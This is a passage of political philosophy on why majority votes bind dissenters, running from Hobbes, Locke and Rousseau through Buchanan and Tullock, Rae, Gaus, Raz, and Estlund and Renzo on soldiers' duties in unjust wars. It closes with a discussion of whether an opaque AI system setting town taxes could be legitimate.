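If people can reasonably doubt that voters are good at identifying just taxes, the town needs another reason why the vote binds the 800. An older and simpler reason is that they agreed to decide by vote. Someone who joins a club that settles its affairs by majority vote can hardly refuse to pay a higher fee because she voted against it. Her single agreement to the rule covers all the decisions the members later make under it, including the ones she dislikes. The social contract theorists of the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries tried to explain political power this way.

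### The first agreement

In the chapter *Of the Rights of Sovereigns by Institution* in *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes supposes that a crowd of people without a government agree to authorise whichever ruler or assembly most of them choose. The agreement covers those who vote against the choice as well as those who vote for it. Hobbes argues that anyone who joined the meeting showed by joining that he would abide by its result. He also gives a reason to submit that does not depend on having agreed. Whether or not a person took part, he must either submit or remain in the earlier condition of war, in which anyone may kill him without injustice.

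For Hobbes, the agreement also limits what people may say about the decisions. Each subject has authorised the sovereign's acts as if they were his own, so if he accuses the sovereign of injuring him, he is accusing himself. The sovereign can commit "iniquity" but not injustice. The 800 would have to not only accept the levy as binding and pay it, but also stop saying that it wrongs them. They also could not claim that the sovereign had broken the agreement, because the subjects made it only with one another.

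In John Locke's *Second Treatise of Government* (1689), each individual consents to form one community, and the majority may then act for the whole. Locke reasons that a single body has to move one way, and that it goes where the greater force carries it. He adds that unanimity is almost impossible, since illness and business keep people away from assemblies, and those who attend have different opinions and interests. And if a person had to obey only the decrees he himself thought fit, he would be as free as before, and the agreement would mean nothing.

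The last of these arguments is the best. It shows that an agreement to accept group decisions must cover some decisions that a person opposes, but not that a bare majority should make them. A community with a two-thirds rule can also act as one body. Locke allows for this, since he says that the majority decides unless the members have expressly agreed on a larger number.

In *That We Must Always Go Back to a First Convention*, a chapter of *The Social Contract* (1762), Jean-Jacques Rousseau asks how a hundred people who want a master can have the right to vote on behalf of ten who do not. He answers that majority voting is itself a convention and "presupposes unanimity, on one occasion at least". One unanimous agreement would prevent an endless regress of votes about voting rules, because nobody would be left to object.

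Rousseau is also more lenient than Hobbes towards people who refuse the original contract. In a later chapter, *Voting*, he writes that their opposition does not invalidate the contract but only excludes them from it, making them "foreigners among citizens". In the same chapter he suggests, as rules of thumb, that the graver the question, the closer the vote should come to unanimity, and the more urgent the question, the smaller the majority needed. He does not explain how to weigh gravity against urgency.

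### The rule with the lowest expected cost

In *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock proposed a way to choose a decision rule. In its sixth chapter, "A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions", they imagine one person considering how many members of a group should have to agree before the group acts. One kind of cost she expects is *external costs*, which other people's decisions impose on her, such as a tax she did not want. These normally fall as more people have to agree, and they are zero under unanimity because she can block anything that would harm her.

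*Decision-making costs* are the time and effort it takes to reach agreement. They rise as more people have to agree, and very steeply near unanimity. A group that needs only some of its members to agree can turn to somebody else when one demands exorbitant terms, but if it needs all of them, each can hold out for the whole benefit of the deal. A rational person therefore chooses the rule with the lowest sum of the two costs. The invented figures below illustrate the method by showing what one resident might expect to lose each year, in dollars.

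| Voters who must agree | Cost of others' decisions | Cost of reaching decisions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one | 900 | 0 | 900 |
| A quarter | 500 | 20 | 520 |
| Just over half | 260 | 60 | 320 |
| Two-thirds | 140 | 110 | 250 |
| Nine-tenths | 30 | 400 | 430 |
| All | 0 | 1,500 | 1,500 |

The cost in the first row is so high because any voter could, for example, order repairs to her own street at the whole town's expense. On these figures the resident would choose the two-thirds rule, under which the levy would have failed. Different figures could lead her to choose a simple majority, but Buchanan and Tullock see nothing special about the halfway point and remark that 51 per cent does not seem much preferable to 49.

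They also expect a rational person to want different rules for different matters. Suppose the town could take people's houses, and the costs in the second column were ten times as high. The two-thirds rule would then cost the resident $1,510, unanimity $1,500 and the nine-tenths rule $700. This example makes Rousseau's first rule of thumb more precise. If reaching agreement cost almost nothing, she would always want to require everyone's consent, as Buchanan and Tullock note in *The Rule of Unanimity*. In *The Costs of Decision-Making* they treat the cost of reaching decisions as the only rational economic justification for requiring less.

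Whether the resident would let the town decide depends on the rule. Suppose that leaving schools to private arrangements would cost her $400 a year. Given the figures in the table, she would hand schools over to the town under simple majority or two-thirds rule, but not under any of the other rules. Agreeing to public schools under a two-thirds rule therefore does not commit her to them under every rule.

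This is one person's calculation, and others may make different ones. Buchanan and Tullock acknowledge that combining these choices would require a further rule, that choosing that rule would require another, and so on. They set the problem aside by assuming unanimity at the constitutional stage. They think people can reach it because nobody at that stage knows which side she will be on in later votes, much as players can discuss the rules of a game before they know whom the rules will favour. Any remaining disagreements are about how the rules would work, and discussion should be able to reduce them.

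Uncertainty of this kind would remove much of the selfish bargaining. But Ruth and Daniel disagree about whether a court should be able to strike down the levy because they honestly differ over which arrangement works better, not because they are bargaining. Discussion may never settle that. By Buchanan and Tullock's own account, unanimity also takes more time and effort than any other rule, and a meeting to choose a constitution would face the same burden.

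### How often a voter gets her way

A better-known argument for simple majority leaves out the time and effort of reaching decisions. Rae (1969), in *Decision-Rules and Individual Values in Constitutional Choice*, asks how many votes a proposal should need if a typical committee member wants the committee to reject proposals she supports, or adopt ones she opposes, as seldom as possible. Taylor (1969), in *Proof of a theorem on majority rule*, proved that the answer is a simple majority.

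The result assumes that the member does not know what her future preferences will be, and that the others vote independently of her and of one another. Rae's version also assumes that each member is equally likely to vote for or against a proposal, that nobody is indifferent, and that everybody cares equally about every issue.

If three voters each vote yes or no independently and with equal probability, a voter loses under majority rule only when both of the others vote the opposite way. This happens a quarter of the time, so her vote matches the outcome 3/4 of the time. Under a unanimity rule, where a proposal passes only if all three support it, she always gets her way when she votes no. When she votes yes, she gets her way only if both of the others vote yes too, which happens a quarter of the time. Her vote therefore matches the outcome with probability 1/2 + (1/2 × 1/4), or 5/8. A rule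 that lets any one voter pass a proposal also gives 5/8, since it only swaps the roles of yes and no.

The advantage shrinks as the group grows. In a town with 2,001 voters, the same calculation gives each voter about a 50.9 per cent chance of getting her way under majority rule, compared with almost exactly 50 per cent under unanimity and 50 per cent with a coin toss. If residents really voted in this independent and evenly balanced way, they would have only a very slight reason to prefer voting to the coin. Majority rule does better when opinion is lopsided, as in the levy vote, where 60 per cent got what they voted for.

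The assumption of equal intensity also matters. Suppose that every proposal before a group of three gives two of them $100 each and costs the third $500, and that everyone is equally likely to be the third. Majority rule would pass every proposal. Each person would get her way two times out of three, but would lose $100 per proposal on average. Under unanimity nothing would pass, so all three would prefer it beforehand. Rae set intensity aside as theoretically intractable. Schmitz and Tröger (2010) let it vary, and compare rules that treat voters alike and give them no reason to misreport their preferences. They find that majority voting is still the best of these rules for everyone in advance if people's preferences are independent. If preferences are correlated, other rules can sometimes be better for everybody.

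Agreement on a rule can also rest on a mistake. *Robust Voting under Uncertainty* (Nakada, Nitzan and Ui, 2025) describes a group that will vote on an amendment. Some members favour the amendment and believe that more than two-thirds of the group agree with them. The rest oppose it and also believe that more than two-thirds are on their side. If someone proposes a two-thirds rule, everyone will support it, since everyone expects to win. Economists call this *spurious unanimity*, because the beliefs behind it cannot all be true. Such agreement would not satisfy Estlund's requirement, since the two camps have no common justification for the rule.

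### From "I would have agreed" to "I am bound"

The residents in these models never agree to anything. The arguments show which rule a person would have chosen before she knew how the votes would go. Rawls argued similarly for his principles of justice, from what people would choose if they did not know their place in society. In 1973 the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin objected that a hypothetical contract is not a contract at all, not even a weak one, because nobody has made it. Engelmann (2010), in *The Original Position Revisited*, summarises the claim as being that hypothetical agreements do not bind, so Rawls's argument does not justify his principles.

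In Dworkin's example, the owner of a painting does not know on Monday that it is valuable, and would sell it for $100. On Tuesday she learns its value. A buyer cannot demand it for $100 on Wednesday because she would have taken that price on Monday. A bargain that would have been fair beforehand can be unfair to enforce afterwards on someone who never made it. If she had sold the painting on Monday, the buyer would have a strong reason to hold her to the sale, even though she had miscalculated.

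A resident who owns an expensive house, has a small income and often loses votes on taxes might have agreed to majority rule if asked before she knew any of this. Dworkin allowed that the reasons why someone would have agreed to a rule may also be reasons for enforcing it, but then those reasons justify it and the imaginary agreement adds nothing. In Rae's model, the reason was that majority rule would give her what she wanted more often than other voting rules would. Once she knows which side she is usually on, that reason may no longer apply to her.

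Estlund's requirement avoids Dworkin's objection because it does not rely on a claim about what anyone would have agreed to. Estlund contrasts government with medicine, where a doctor's right to treat patients comes mainly from their consent. Most people have never consented to the government that rules them, so its authority must have some other basis. When a religious group claims to know the truth and to be entitled to rule, he thinks the problem is that others do not believe it has this knowledge, not simply that they have not consented. Even normative consent depends on whether refusing would be wrong, not on a prediction that people would have accepted.

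#### Permanent minorities

Buchanan and Tullock say that their analysis has little relevance to a society sharply divided by class, race or religion, if the division makes coalitions predictable and one of them has a clear advantage when the constitution is drawn up. On economic grounds alone, members of a dominant group would never agree to give the others an equal part in government. The weaker group would also lack the usual reason to accept majority rule. If the town's 800 always voted together and always lost to the same 1,200, they would never get their way, whereas they would get it half the time if decisions were made by coin toss.

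Majority rule can leave the same people losing every vote. Nakada and colleagues show that, if ties are impossible, voters under majority rule get their way more than half the time on average, whatever pattern their preferences follow. In the divided town the average is 60 per cent, although 1,200 people always get their way and 800 never do.

Small coalitions can have a similar effect even where there is no prior division. Rae calculates that in a committee of five independent voters, each can expect to get her way 11/16 of the time under majority rule. If three of them agree to settle every question among themselves first and then vote as a bloc, each of the three gets her way 12/16 of the time. The other two now get their way only half the time, because the bloc decides every vote, though they may have agreed to majority rule when the odds were 11/16 for everyone.

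Buchanan and Tullock argue that people need not worry much about divisions between groups as long as they can move from one group to another, so that coalitions do not last. Rousseau thought that the majority has the right to decide only while it still expresses the general will, and that otherwise there is no liberty, whichever side a person takes. Estlund does not treat constantly losing votes as a moral problem in itself. But on a contract theory like Buchanan and Tullock's, it matters even if every tax is just, because the losers agreed, or would have agreed, in the expectation of sometimes winning.

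#### Later generations

Even if the town's founders unanimously agreed to majority rule, today's residents did not. Locke held that a father's agreement cannot bind his children, who are as free when they grow up as he was. He answered the objection that history records no such founding agreements by saying that governments are generally older than written records. We may as well suppose, he wrote, that the soldiers of ancient armies were never children because we hear little of them before they were men. But we know independently that every soldier was once a child, and we don't know independently that governments began by agreement.

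Locke argued that later generations give *tacit consent* through their conduct. He held that anyone who owns land under a government, lodges there for a week or merely travels on its highways consents to obey its laws for as long as they do so. People who inherit or buy land take it on the condition that it remains subject to the community. On this view, the town's homeowners accepted the power to tax their houses when they acquired them. Rousseau likewise wrote that once a state exists, living in it counts as consent.

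If using a road is enough for tacit consent, consent is too easy to give. A resident would have consented just as much if the town let only people with surnames from A to M vote, since she would use the same roads and own the same house. Her conduct therefore cannot show that she accepts one procedure rather than another. She could avoid consenting only by selling her house and leaving, and she may stay only because of the cost of moving. Locke himself held that living quietly under a government does not make someone a member of the society without an express promise.

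### A condition that has to go on holding

People make an agreement at a particular time, and it is useful because it still binds them after they change their minds. Estlund's requirement, however, has to be met whenever the town uses force, whatever anyone agreed to in the past.

Later generations therefore pose no special difficulty for Estlund. The town owes a resident who turns eighteen the same justification for its procedure that it owes everyone else. That justification has to be one she could accept now, if her outlook is qualified, and it does not depend on her grandparents' promise.

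But a standing condition can stop holding. Suppose the juries in Prejuria convicted 50 of the 100 people they tried, and the residents had good reason to think about 45 of the 50 were guilty. Years later, DNA tests show that 60 of the 100 were guilty, including only 30 of the 50 who were convicted. Convicting 50 people at random would, on average, have done as well. A qualified person can now reject the claim that the juries tend to be right, so the argument for obeying them fails, even though nobody has withdrawn consent. If the residents had all sworn to obey the juries, that oath would still exist.

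This example assumes that authority depends on what people could accept on the evidence they have. If the facts alone mattered, the juries would never have had authority, since they were never better than chance. Estlund refuses to make legitimacy depend on truths that qualified people can reasonably doubt, so the evidence-based reading seems closer to his view. On that reading, the juries had authority before the tests and lost it afterwards.

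The town collects the levy every year, so it has to be able to justify the levy every year. If an audit found that the meetings before the vote had relied on faked figures, a resident could reject the claim that the vote was a good way to find a just tax, and the town would need to vote again before sending more bills. If the vote had been sound and the town's meetings had become corrupt only later, new laws would lack a justification, but the old levy would still have one, because its justification depends on the vote that produced it. It therefore matters when a procedure changed, which can be hard to establish if the procedure runs on software, because updates may alter it between decisions.

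One mistaken verdict does not have this effect, since people who accept a procedure as better than chance already expect it to make mistakes. The 800 also do not make the vote unacceptable by changing their minds about it without a reason that a qualified outlook could hold. Still, Estlund's condition is less secure than a promise, because opponents of a procedure need only produce enough evidence to make doubt reasonable for someone qualified. People who keep losing votes have a strong incentive to look for that evidence.

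Several procedures may be acceptable at once. If all the residents actually agreed on one of them, they would have a reason, beyond its acceptability, to use that one rather than the others for as long as it remained acceptable.

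## How far acceptance of a procedure covers bad outcomes

Any procedure the residents adopt may one day produce something much worse than an unfair levy. Theories of legitimacy differ in how much they require of a verdict before it can bind. For Hobbes, subjects authorise almost anything the sovereign does. Estlund and Rawls exclude only the worst injustices. The political philosopher Gerald Gaus requires each law to be better than no law from the point of view of every member of the public. Correctness theories hold that only correct verdicts bind.

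### Laws that no vote could justify

Estlund considers whether the procedure itself might set the limits, so that any vote that produced a monstrous law would turn out to have been defective. He grants that actual monstrous laws usually come from defective procedures. But all actual procedures have defects, so this doesn't show that a better procedure would have avoided the result. Voters can hold any views, however vicious, so he concludes that even an excellent procedure can produce a law that is neither legitimate nor authoritative.

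One kind of law goes too far because it damages the procedure. If the town's majority voted to take the vote away from the 800, the law would make proper democracy impossible in future. Estlund would like whatever explains the authority of democratic decisions to explain this exception too.

That explanation would not cover every case. If a flawless vote made boiling in oil the punishment for some crime, the law would leave everyone's political rights intact, but nobody could rightly enforce it or have a duty to obey it. Estlund sees no reason to look for a democratic explanation here, since democracy is only one part of morality and other parts can limit what a vote may permit.

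Other unjust laws are not bad enough to rule out all legitimacy or authority, but may warrant *civil disobedience* or other resistance. A law must be more than mistaken to warrant this. One of Estlund's examples of an unjust law that still binds is a moderately mistaken tax rate, which fits the levy. He gives no general way to tell the three kinds of law apart, and thinks only a full moral theory could provide one.

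In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls defined civil disobedience as a public, non-violent and conscientious breach of the law, usually aimed at changing a law or policy. He thought it should normally be reserved for substantial and clear injustices, such as denying a minority the vote, and used only after ordinary appeals to the majority have failed. He thought tax laws were usually a poor target, because it is hard to tell whether they are unjust.

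Rawls also held that people in a reasonably just society should comply with unjust laws, within certain limits, provided that the burden of injustice falls more or less evenly on different groups over time. Suppose the town passes ten taxes over the years, and each overcharges the same poorer homeowners by $300 a year. Each tax may be tolerable on its own, but together they cost each of these households $3,000 a year. Residents who applied Estlund's three kinds of law to one tax at a time would miss this combined burden.

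### Gaus's test for each law

In *The Order of Public Reason* (2011), Gaus argues that a law is justified only if every member of the public has reason to prefer it to having no law on the matter. Several rival laws often pass this test, and people disagree about which is best. A procedure such as a vote may then choose among them, but not a law that fails the test.

Suppose that Ann, Ben and Cat are considering four bills about noise at night, and that these are their rankings, from best to worst:

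| | First | Second | Third | Fourth | Fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Ann** | W | X | Y | no law | Z |
| **Ben** | X | Y | W | no law | Z |
| **Cat** | Y | X | no law | W | Z |

Z fails because all three would rather have no law. W fails because Cat would rather have no law. X and Y pass, since everyone ranks them above no law. The three then vote between X and Y, and X wins because Ann and Ben prefer it. Cat loses the vote, but she still prefers X to no law.

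In this example, an unrestricted vote could have given the same result, since X would beat each alternative by a majority. The test makes a difference if W is the only bill on the agenda. Ann and Ben would then pass it by two votes to one, and Cat would be worse off, by her own standards, than with no law. Gaus could not allow W to bind her, but Estlund could, since a noise rule that is slightly too strict is an ordinary mistake.

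The test can also be met for people who always lose. Cat might never get her first choice and still have reason to prefer each law to not having it. The town's 800 would have no such reason if the majority used every vote to shift costs on to them.

The most obvious objection is that the test favours people who are content without a law. Suppose Cat likes quiet a little less, and ranks no law above X but below Y. Now only Y passes, so there is nothing left to vote on, and Cat gets her first choice even though the other two prefer X. If she ranked no law first, no bill would pass. She cannot gain this advantage by bluffing, because Gaus's test depends on the reasons people actually have after reasonable reflection. But people who really have little need of a law have more influence over its content than those who need it most.

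A retired owner with a small income and no children at school might reasonably prefer no new school to paying for one. If so, the levy fails under Gaus's approach, however many of her neighbours want it. Gaus accepts that his approach leans towards classical liberalism, with its limited state, and he defended that in a 2010 essay. His basic reason is that people have to justify coercing others but don't have to justify wanting to be left alone.

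That is a good reason if having no law really leaves people alone. But the retired owner already benefits from laws that use force to protect her house and savings. A family that cannot afford private lessons might ask why the comparison should start from a town that enforces her property rights but provides no school. Lister's example of the law on domestic assault raised the same difficulty about what counts as the state doing nothing.

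The results also depend on how people divide up the laws. Suppose a new road would be worth $300 to Ann and $300 to Ben but would cost Cat $100, while a playground would be worth $300 to Cat and $100 to Ben but would cost Ann $100. Each proposal fails on its own because it would leave one person worse off. Combined into a single law, they pass, leaving Ann $200 better off, Ben $400 and Cat $200. Conversely, separating the levy from the school would produce a levy that leaves everyone who pays it worse off.

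A defender of the test could say that laws belong together when one cannot work without the other. This would join the levy to the school but separate the road from the playground. It would not settle every case, since almost all laws depend on courts, police and taxes. If that dependence made them one law, the test would apply to the whole legal system at once. Nearly everyone prefers a legal system to none, so even W would pass as a small part of it.

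### Clear mistakes and great mistakes

It may be hard for people to accept a procedure's small mistakes and disregard its large ones, because, as Raz points out in *The Morality of Freedom*, a *great* mistake is not the same as a *clear* one. In his example, someone adds up thirty prices, one of which ends in 50 cents while the rest are in whole dollars. If the total is in whole dollars, the mistake is clear, although it may be only 50 cents. Another total might be wrong by thousands of dollars, and nobody could tell without doing the sum again.

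Raz distinguishes clear mistakes from great ones because people benefit from an authority by not redoing its work. Someone can notice a clear mistake without going through all the reasons again, so an authority could still be useful if its clearly mistaken directives did not bind. But to find out whether a mistake is great, a person may have to go through the reasons the authority was supposed to weigh for her. Raz takes no position on whether clearly mistaken directives bind.

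A limit based on gravity excludes the most harmful verdicts, but some of them will be hard to identify. A limit based on clarity is easier to apply, but it could release people from accepting a harmless error, such as a tax bill that is obviously one dollar too high, and still bind them to a disaster that nobody has noticed. Rawls's rule for civil disobedience requires an injustice to be both substantial and clear. That makes sense for public protest, since protesters need to persuade others, but it would be a poor rule for deciding whether a law is legitimate, because a law can be an atrocity even when its injustice is hidden.

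### The soldier in an unjust war

A mistaken order to fight is a much harder case than a mistaken tax, because people who obey it may kill others who have done nothing to lose their right to life. In *On Following Orders in an Unjust War* (2007), Estlund asks whether volunteer soldiers should obey an otherwise proper order when the war is unjust.

Francisco de Vitoria, a sixteenth-century Spanish theologian, held that a soldier must not fight in a war that seems to him patently unjust, even if his prince orders it. The American political theorist Michael Walzer holds that soldiers, including Hitler's general Erwin Rommel, are not to blame for an unjust war if they obey the rules about how to fight. Estlund holds that a soldier can have a duty to fight in an unjust war, but only if his government has made a serious effort to find out whether the war is just.

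Estlund starts with the example of a jailer, which extends the idea that a jury's mistaken verdict can be binding. A court sentences a man to 20 years for embezzling $1,000, though anything over 5 years is indefensible. The jailer could let him escape after 5 years without anyone knowing it was deliberate. Estlund thinks the jailer may, and should, hold him for the full term. He adds that the jailer may protest first, and may resign after giving notice. But if the jailer could resign on the spot to avoid this order, so could each of his replacements, and nobody would have a duty to carry out the sentence.

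Estlund extends this to an executioner who believes that a properly convicted person is innocent, assuming that capital punishment is sometimes just. Jeff McMahan, a leading critic of the idea that soldiers may fight in unjust wars, had rejected this sort of argument because he thought some acts are too objectionable for any just institution to make permissible, including executing someone known to be innocent. Estlund replies that anyone who agrees must either tell the jailer to ignore the court too or explain why execution is different from imprisonment. McMahan can accept the first option. On the second, Estlund sets aside the possibility that new evidence will free a prisoner, but this is surely part of why execution seems worse.

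Estlund thinks the process that led to an order makes it permissible to obey. Suppose a town replaced trials with a vote on whom people would like to see punished. The vote could be fair, with the defendant voting too, but nobody would be trying to find out who was guilty. The jailer could no longer say that someone else had dealt with that question. Estlund's *honest mistake standard* requires a competent effort to impose the harm only when it is just. For war, he thinks this requires a democracy with open and often adversarial debate. Official deception and severe limits on debate count against a government. Nazi Germany plainly failed the standard, so its soldiers could not defend themselves by saying they were following orders.

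Even an order based on an honest mistake binds only within a *range of error*. An order falls outside the range if it would be far from just even on the authority's own account of the facts, or if that account is far from any reasonable reading of the evidence. Suppose justice requires an army to give prisoners three meals a day, and commanders cut this to two to save supplies. Soldiers may still have to carry out that order, but an order to torture the prisoners would not bind them. The legal philosopher David Luban noted that this limit resembles a formula the German jurist Gustav Radbruch proposed in 1946, under which unjust law prevails until its conflict with justice becomes unbearable.

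Estlund applied his test to the 2003 American invasion of Iraq, assuming for the sake of argument that the American political process met the honest mistake standard. A soldier with good reason to believe that Iraq was not a threat would still have had to fight if the government's contrary belief was not too unreasonable. If he thought the government's claims were utterly irrational or dishonest, he might have been permitted or even required to refuse.

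#### Renzo's reply

Massimo Renzo criticised this account in *Democratic authority and the duty to fight unjust wars* (2013) and has since developed an alternative. Renzo (2025) argues in *Fighting Unjust Wars* that the soldier's case differs from the jailer's because of who the victims are. A convict lives under the court's authority and may have a duty to accept its decisions, including the mistaken ones. People whom soldiers kill abroad have no duty to accept the decisions of the state that attacks them, so it is hard to see how its orders could affect their right not to be killed.

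Estlund agrees that the attacking state wrongs these victims and denies only that the obedient soldier does. Renzo's point does not refute this, but it weakens the analogy between the jailer and the soldier, since holding the convict may be acceptable partly because of the convict's own relation to the court.

Renzo (2018) argues in *Political Authority and Unjust Wars* that even a mistaken order from a legitimate state acting in good faith creates a real duty, as a promise does, but that other duties can outweigh it. Suppose someone promises to turn on a friend's garden sprinklers and then realises that flipping the switch will electrocute a neighbour. The promise was binding, but the duty not to kill the neighbour is much stronger.

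Renzo thinks that the soldier must normally obey even when he has doubts. The soldier may weigh his duties only if he is justified in believing that the order is mistaken and is sufficiently confident of this. His duty not to help kill innocent people will then usually outweigh his duty to obey. How carefully he must check an order depends on how likely a mistake is and how much harm it would do. Like Raz, Renzo thinks that authorities would be of little use if people had to check every order before obeying.

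Estlund and Renzo therefore disagree about a soldier who knows that his government has made a reasonable mistake. Estlund's 2007 account implies that he should fight, because the mistake is within the range of error. Renzo's implies that he should usually refuse, because he can see that it is a mistake and obeying would mean killing innocent people. Renzo's view of this case is more plausible. But it also implies that two soldiers given the same order may have opposite duties because one has better evidence, which an army would find difficult to organise.

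Estlund (2025) replies in *The Weight of Authority in War* that Renzo's exception depends on the soldier's confidence, not on how terrible the result would be. If obeying would contribute to the collapse of civilisation, and the soldier correctly believes this for good reasons but is not quite confident enough for the exception to apply, it would be absurd to say that he must obey. Renzo answers that if orders lost their force whenever people had such doubts, a state could not rely on its soldiers in a war needed to prevent such a collapse. This is a good argument against treating every doubtful order as void, but it does not rule out requiring less confidence when obeying would be far more dangerous than refusing. Renzo already lets the amount of checking depend on the stakes.

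Estlund also argues that a soldier's orders can matter morally even when he knows they are mistaken. In his example, an army invades a country without violence. The country's leaders reasonably believe they must fight to keep it, but the invaders are too poorly supplied to stay long. A soldier who knows this obeys an order to attack them. If mistaken orders have no moral force, he is a murderer, and he cannot plead ignorance. Many people would find that verdict too harsh. Estlund admits that his own view also has an unattractive implication, since it permits killing on an order the killer knows is mistaken. He claims only that neither view is obviously right.

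He grants that authority may lapse when a procedure has clearly produced a mistake. One explanation he suggests is that a soldier may disobey only because of something that the decision-makers did not consider, and that would have left them with no justification or excuse if they had considered it. Under this rule, a soldier could not justifiably disobey just because he weighs the same evidence differently.

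Christopher Kutz thinks the conflict may have no solution. According to Renzo, Kutz holds that a soldier ordered to fight in an unjust war faces a tragic choice and does something wrong either way. This view would explain why a soldier who later learns that the war was unjust ought to feel regret, and why his victims are in a position to forgive him. But it doesn't help a soldier decide what to do.

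### Who judges when a verdict has gone too far

Someone has to judge whether a verdict is within the limits, and the procedure itself cannot settle this, because a majority that had just taken away the minority's vote could hold another vote and declare that it had done nothing intolerable. If each citizen judges instead, people seem to be relying on private judgment again, and they will obey only the verdicts they approve of. Lefkowitz (2010), in *Legitimate Authority, Following Orders, and Wars of Questionable Justice*, argues that even Estlund's theory leaves room for individuals to assess the justice of the wars they fight.

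The best reply is that whether a charge is wrong and whether it is beyond the limit are different questions. Suppose the levy charges a household $700 a year. Residents' opinions of the just charge range from $200 to $900, and their opinions of when a charge becomes intolerable range from $1,500 to $3,000. Many of them think $700 is wrong, but none of them thinks it is beyond the limit. Their disagreement about the limit would matter only if the charge rose to at least $1,500. They also don't need a theory of just taxation to see that $700 will not ruin the household.

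Asking only the second question also leads to much less disobedience. In the earlier example of 100 laws, 70 are just, 25 are mistaken but tolerable, and 5 are intolerable. Suppose one resident obeys only the laws she thinks just, and she judges each kind correctly 80 per cent of the time. She will refuse to obey 14 of the just laws, 20 of the tolerable ones and 4 of the intolerable ones, or 38 in all. Another resident refuses to obey only the laws she thinks intolerable. She also identifies 4 of the 5 intolerable laws, but she mistakes only 2 per cent of the others for intolerable ones, so she will refuse to obey about 6 laws in all.

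Those figures assume that people seldom mistake an ordinary law for an intolerable one. If the second resident made that mistake 20 per cent of the time, she would refuse to obey 23 laws. People who have just lost a vote are likely to exaggerate how bad the result is, so the distinction is useful only if they make an honest effort to keep the two questions separate.

Estlund's own requirement might seem to help, because it makes the limit more than a matter of private opinion. The case for enforcing the levy includes the claim that it is not gravely unjust, and that claim must be acceptable to every qualified point of view. If the town charged $2,000, a qualified resident who drew the line at $1,500 could reject that claim. A neighbour who drew the line at $3,000 would find the charge tolerable, but she should still agree that the town may not collect it. In effect, the limit would be the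 lowest one that any qualified person draws.

This gives a lot of power to people with extreme views. The resident who thinks any tax on a home is theft sets the limit at zero, and it is not clear how Estlund could disqualify her outlook without relying on a view about property that she conscientiously rejects.

For some verdicts, the second question is no easier than the first. If a government goes to war because of secret intelligence, a soldier may have no way of telling whether the intelligence is close to the truth. He may be able to find out something about the procedure, such as whether opponents of the war could speak freely, whether officials had lied before, and whether anyone independent had checked the evidence. Estlund holds that soldiers have to judge for themselves whether the process was good enough. A soldier can do this without deciding whether the war is just, but he can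 still get it wrong. A government that wants an unjust war has a strong reason to make the process look better than it was.

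## Whether an AI decision procedure could be acceptable to all qualified views

Suppose that after the argument over the levy, the town's council proposes replacing votes on taxes with an AI system. Each spring the system would use the town's accounts, the register of house values and the residents' tax returns to set a charge for every household. The town would collect the charge unless a review panel changed it. This is an *AI decision procedure*, an arrangement in which an AI system's output settles a public question unless a stated route of review changes it. The council argues that the system would set fairer taxes than the voters do.

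Even if the council is right about that, it doesn't follow that the system should set the taxes. Estlund calls it the *expert/boss fallacy* to infer that people are entitled to rule because they know best what to do. Anyone who makes this inference still has to answer his question, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?"

Estlund adds that anyone who thinks the most knowledgeable should rule must accept their rule even when she is mistaken. For example, a resident who thinks the most accurate system should set taxes must agree to obey it even if she is wrongly convinced that it is inaccurate.

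Estlund's argument relies on the claim that qualified people cannot agree on who the experts are. *Estlund on Epistocracy* objects that the argument therefore does not block every form of rule by experts. Its own, more modest reason for resisting such rule is that the available options may depend on who decides. Residents might pay $700 each for a school if they had voted for it, but refuse to pay more than $300 on a machine's instructions. The voters could then build a school that the machine could not, even if the machine always made the best choice available to it.

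The qualified acceptability requirement does not limit decision-making to human beings. But the council's justification would need the premise that the system does better than chance, and about as well as any other procedure that people could defend to everyone. If all qualified people could see that the system did far better than the vote, Estlund's argument for the vote would fail, because the vote would no longer be close to the best such procedure.

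### Danaher's argument from opacity

Critics often call automated decisions illegitimate, but *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (2024) complains that they have mostly done so without engaging with what political philosophers have written about legitimacy. John Danaher is an exception, since he builds on Estlund. Danaher (2016), in *The Threat of Algocracy*, uses *algocracy* for government in which computer algorithms collect, organise and help to process the data behind decisions, and so limit what people in the system can do. Officials may have a larger or smaller part in it. In a tax office, software might pick people to audit only when an official asks, or it might search constantly and issue recommendations that officials can override, or it might run without any officials at all. His argument is short:

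1. A legitimate decision procedure must allow people to take part in it and comprehend it.
2. Increasing reliance on algocratic systems limits how far people can do either.
3. So reliance on these systems threatens legitimacy.

Danaher thinks legitimacy depends both on a procedure's results and on how it treats people. He would not accept a court that mistreated witnesses to make its verdicts more accurate, or one that treated everyone with respect but clearly reached bad decisions. He also reads Estlund as requiring that the people affected by a procedure be able to understand the reasons behind it. If software selects people for tax audits, Danaher thinks they must be able to examine the factors it relies on, though not every detail. He does not think it is enough for them to know that the software looks for likely evaders.

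Danaher illustrates the second premise with the way Amazon stocks some of its warehouses. Software assigns each item to wherever there is shelf space, so very different products sit side by side. Workers understand that the purpose is efficiency, but they cannot find anything unless the software plots a route for them. He expects public decisions to become similarly hard to understand. Companies protect their software as trade secrets, and governments don't want people to game it. Machine-learning systems derive their own rules from data, and often even their programmers cannot tell why they produce a given output. New programs also run on top of many older ones, so understanding one of them is not enough.

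Danaher does not conclude that governments should give up algorithmic decision systems. They could help understaffed tax agencies, and in some fields algorithms predict better than human experts. He also discusses Tal Zarsky's argument that automation protects minorities by leaving less to officials' discretion. Danaher doesn't endorse this, since designers can build their own biases into software, but he thinks careful designers might reduce them. He considers several ways to keep people involved, from human review to merging humans with machines, and doubts that any of them would be enough on its own.

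Chomanski (2022), in *Legitimacy and Automated Decisions*, restates the argument and finds that it depends on a very strong condition: a government's decisions have no legitimacy without comprehension and informed participation. He suggests a weaker condition, that their absence is a *prima facie* reason to think the decisions are less legitimate. A government that wants to use an opaque system would then have to justify doing so, and might succeed. The weaker condition is more plausible, but it fits awkwardly with Estlund's account, on which enforcing a charge is either permissible or not. The town could know that the system's charges are somewhat less legitimate than the voters' levy and still not know whether it may collect them.

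Chomanski is more critical of governments that publish how a system works and then call it comprehensible. He imagines a city that must consult the public before changing its laws, and holds the meeting somewhere that people can reach only by helicopter. Anyone may attend, but few can afford to. Learning enough to understand an algorithm also takes a lot of time and effort, and one citizen has little reason to make that effort when her vote is unlikely to change anything. The people whom a welfare or child-protection system affects most are often the least able to make it. If the town published the levy system's code, the poorer homeowners among the 800 would probably gain less from it than residents who work with software.

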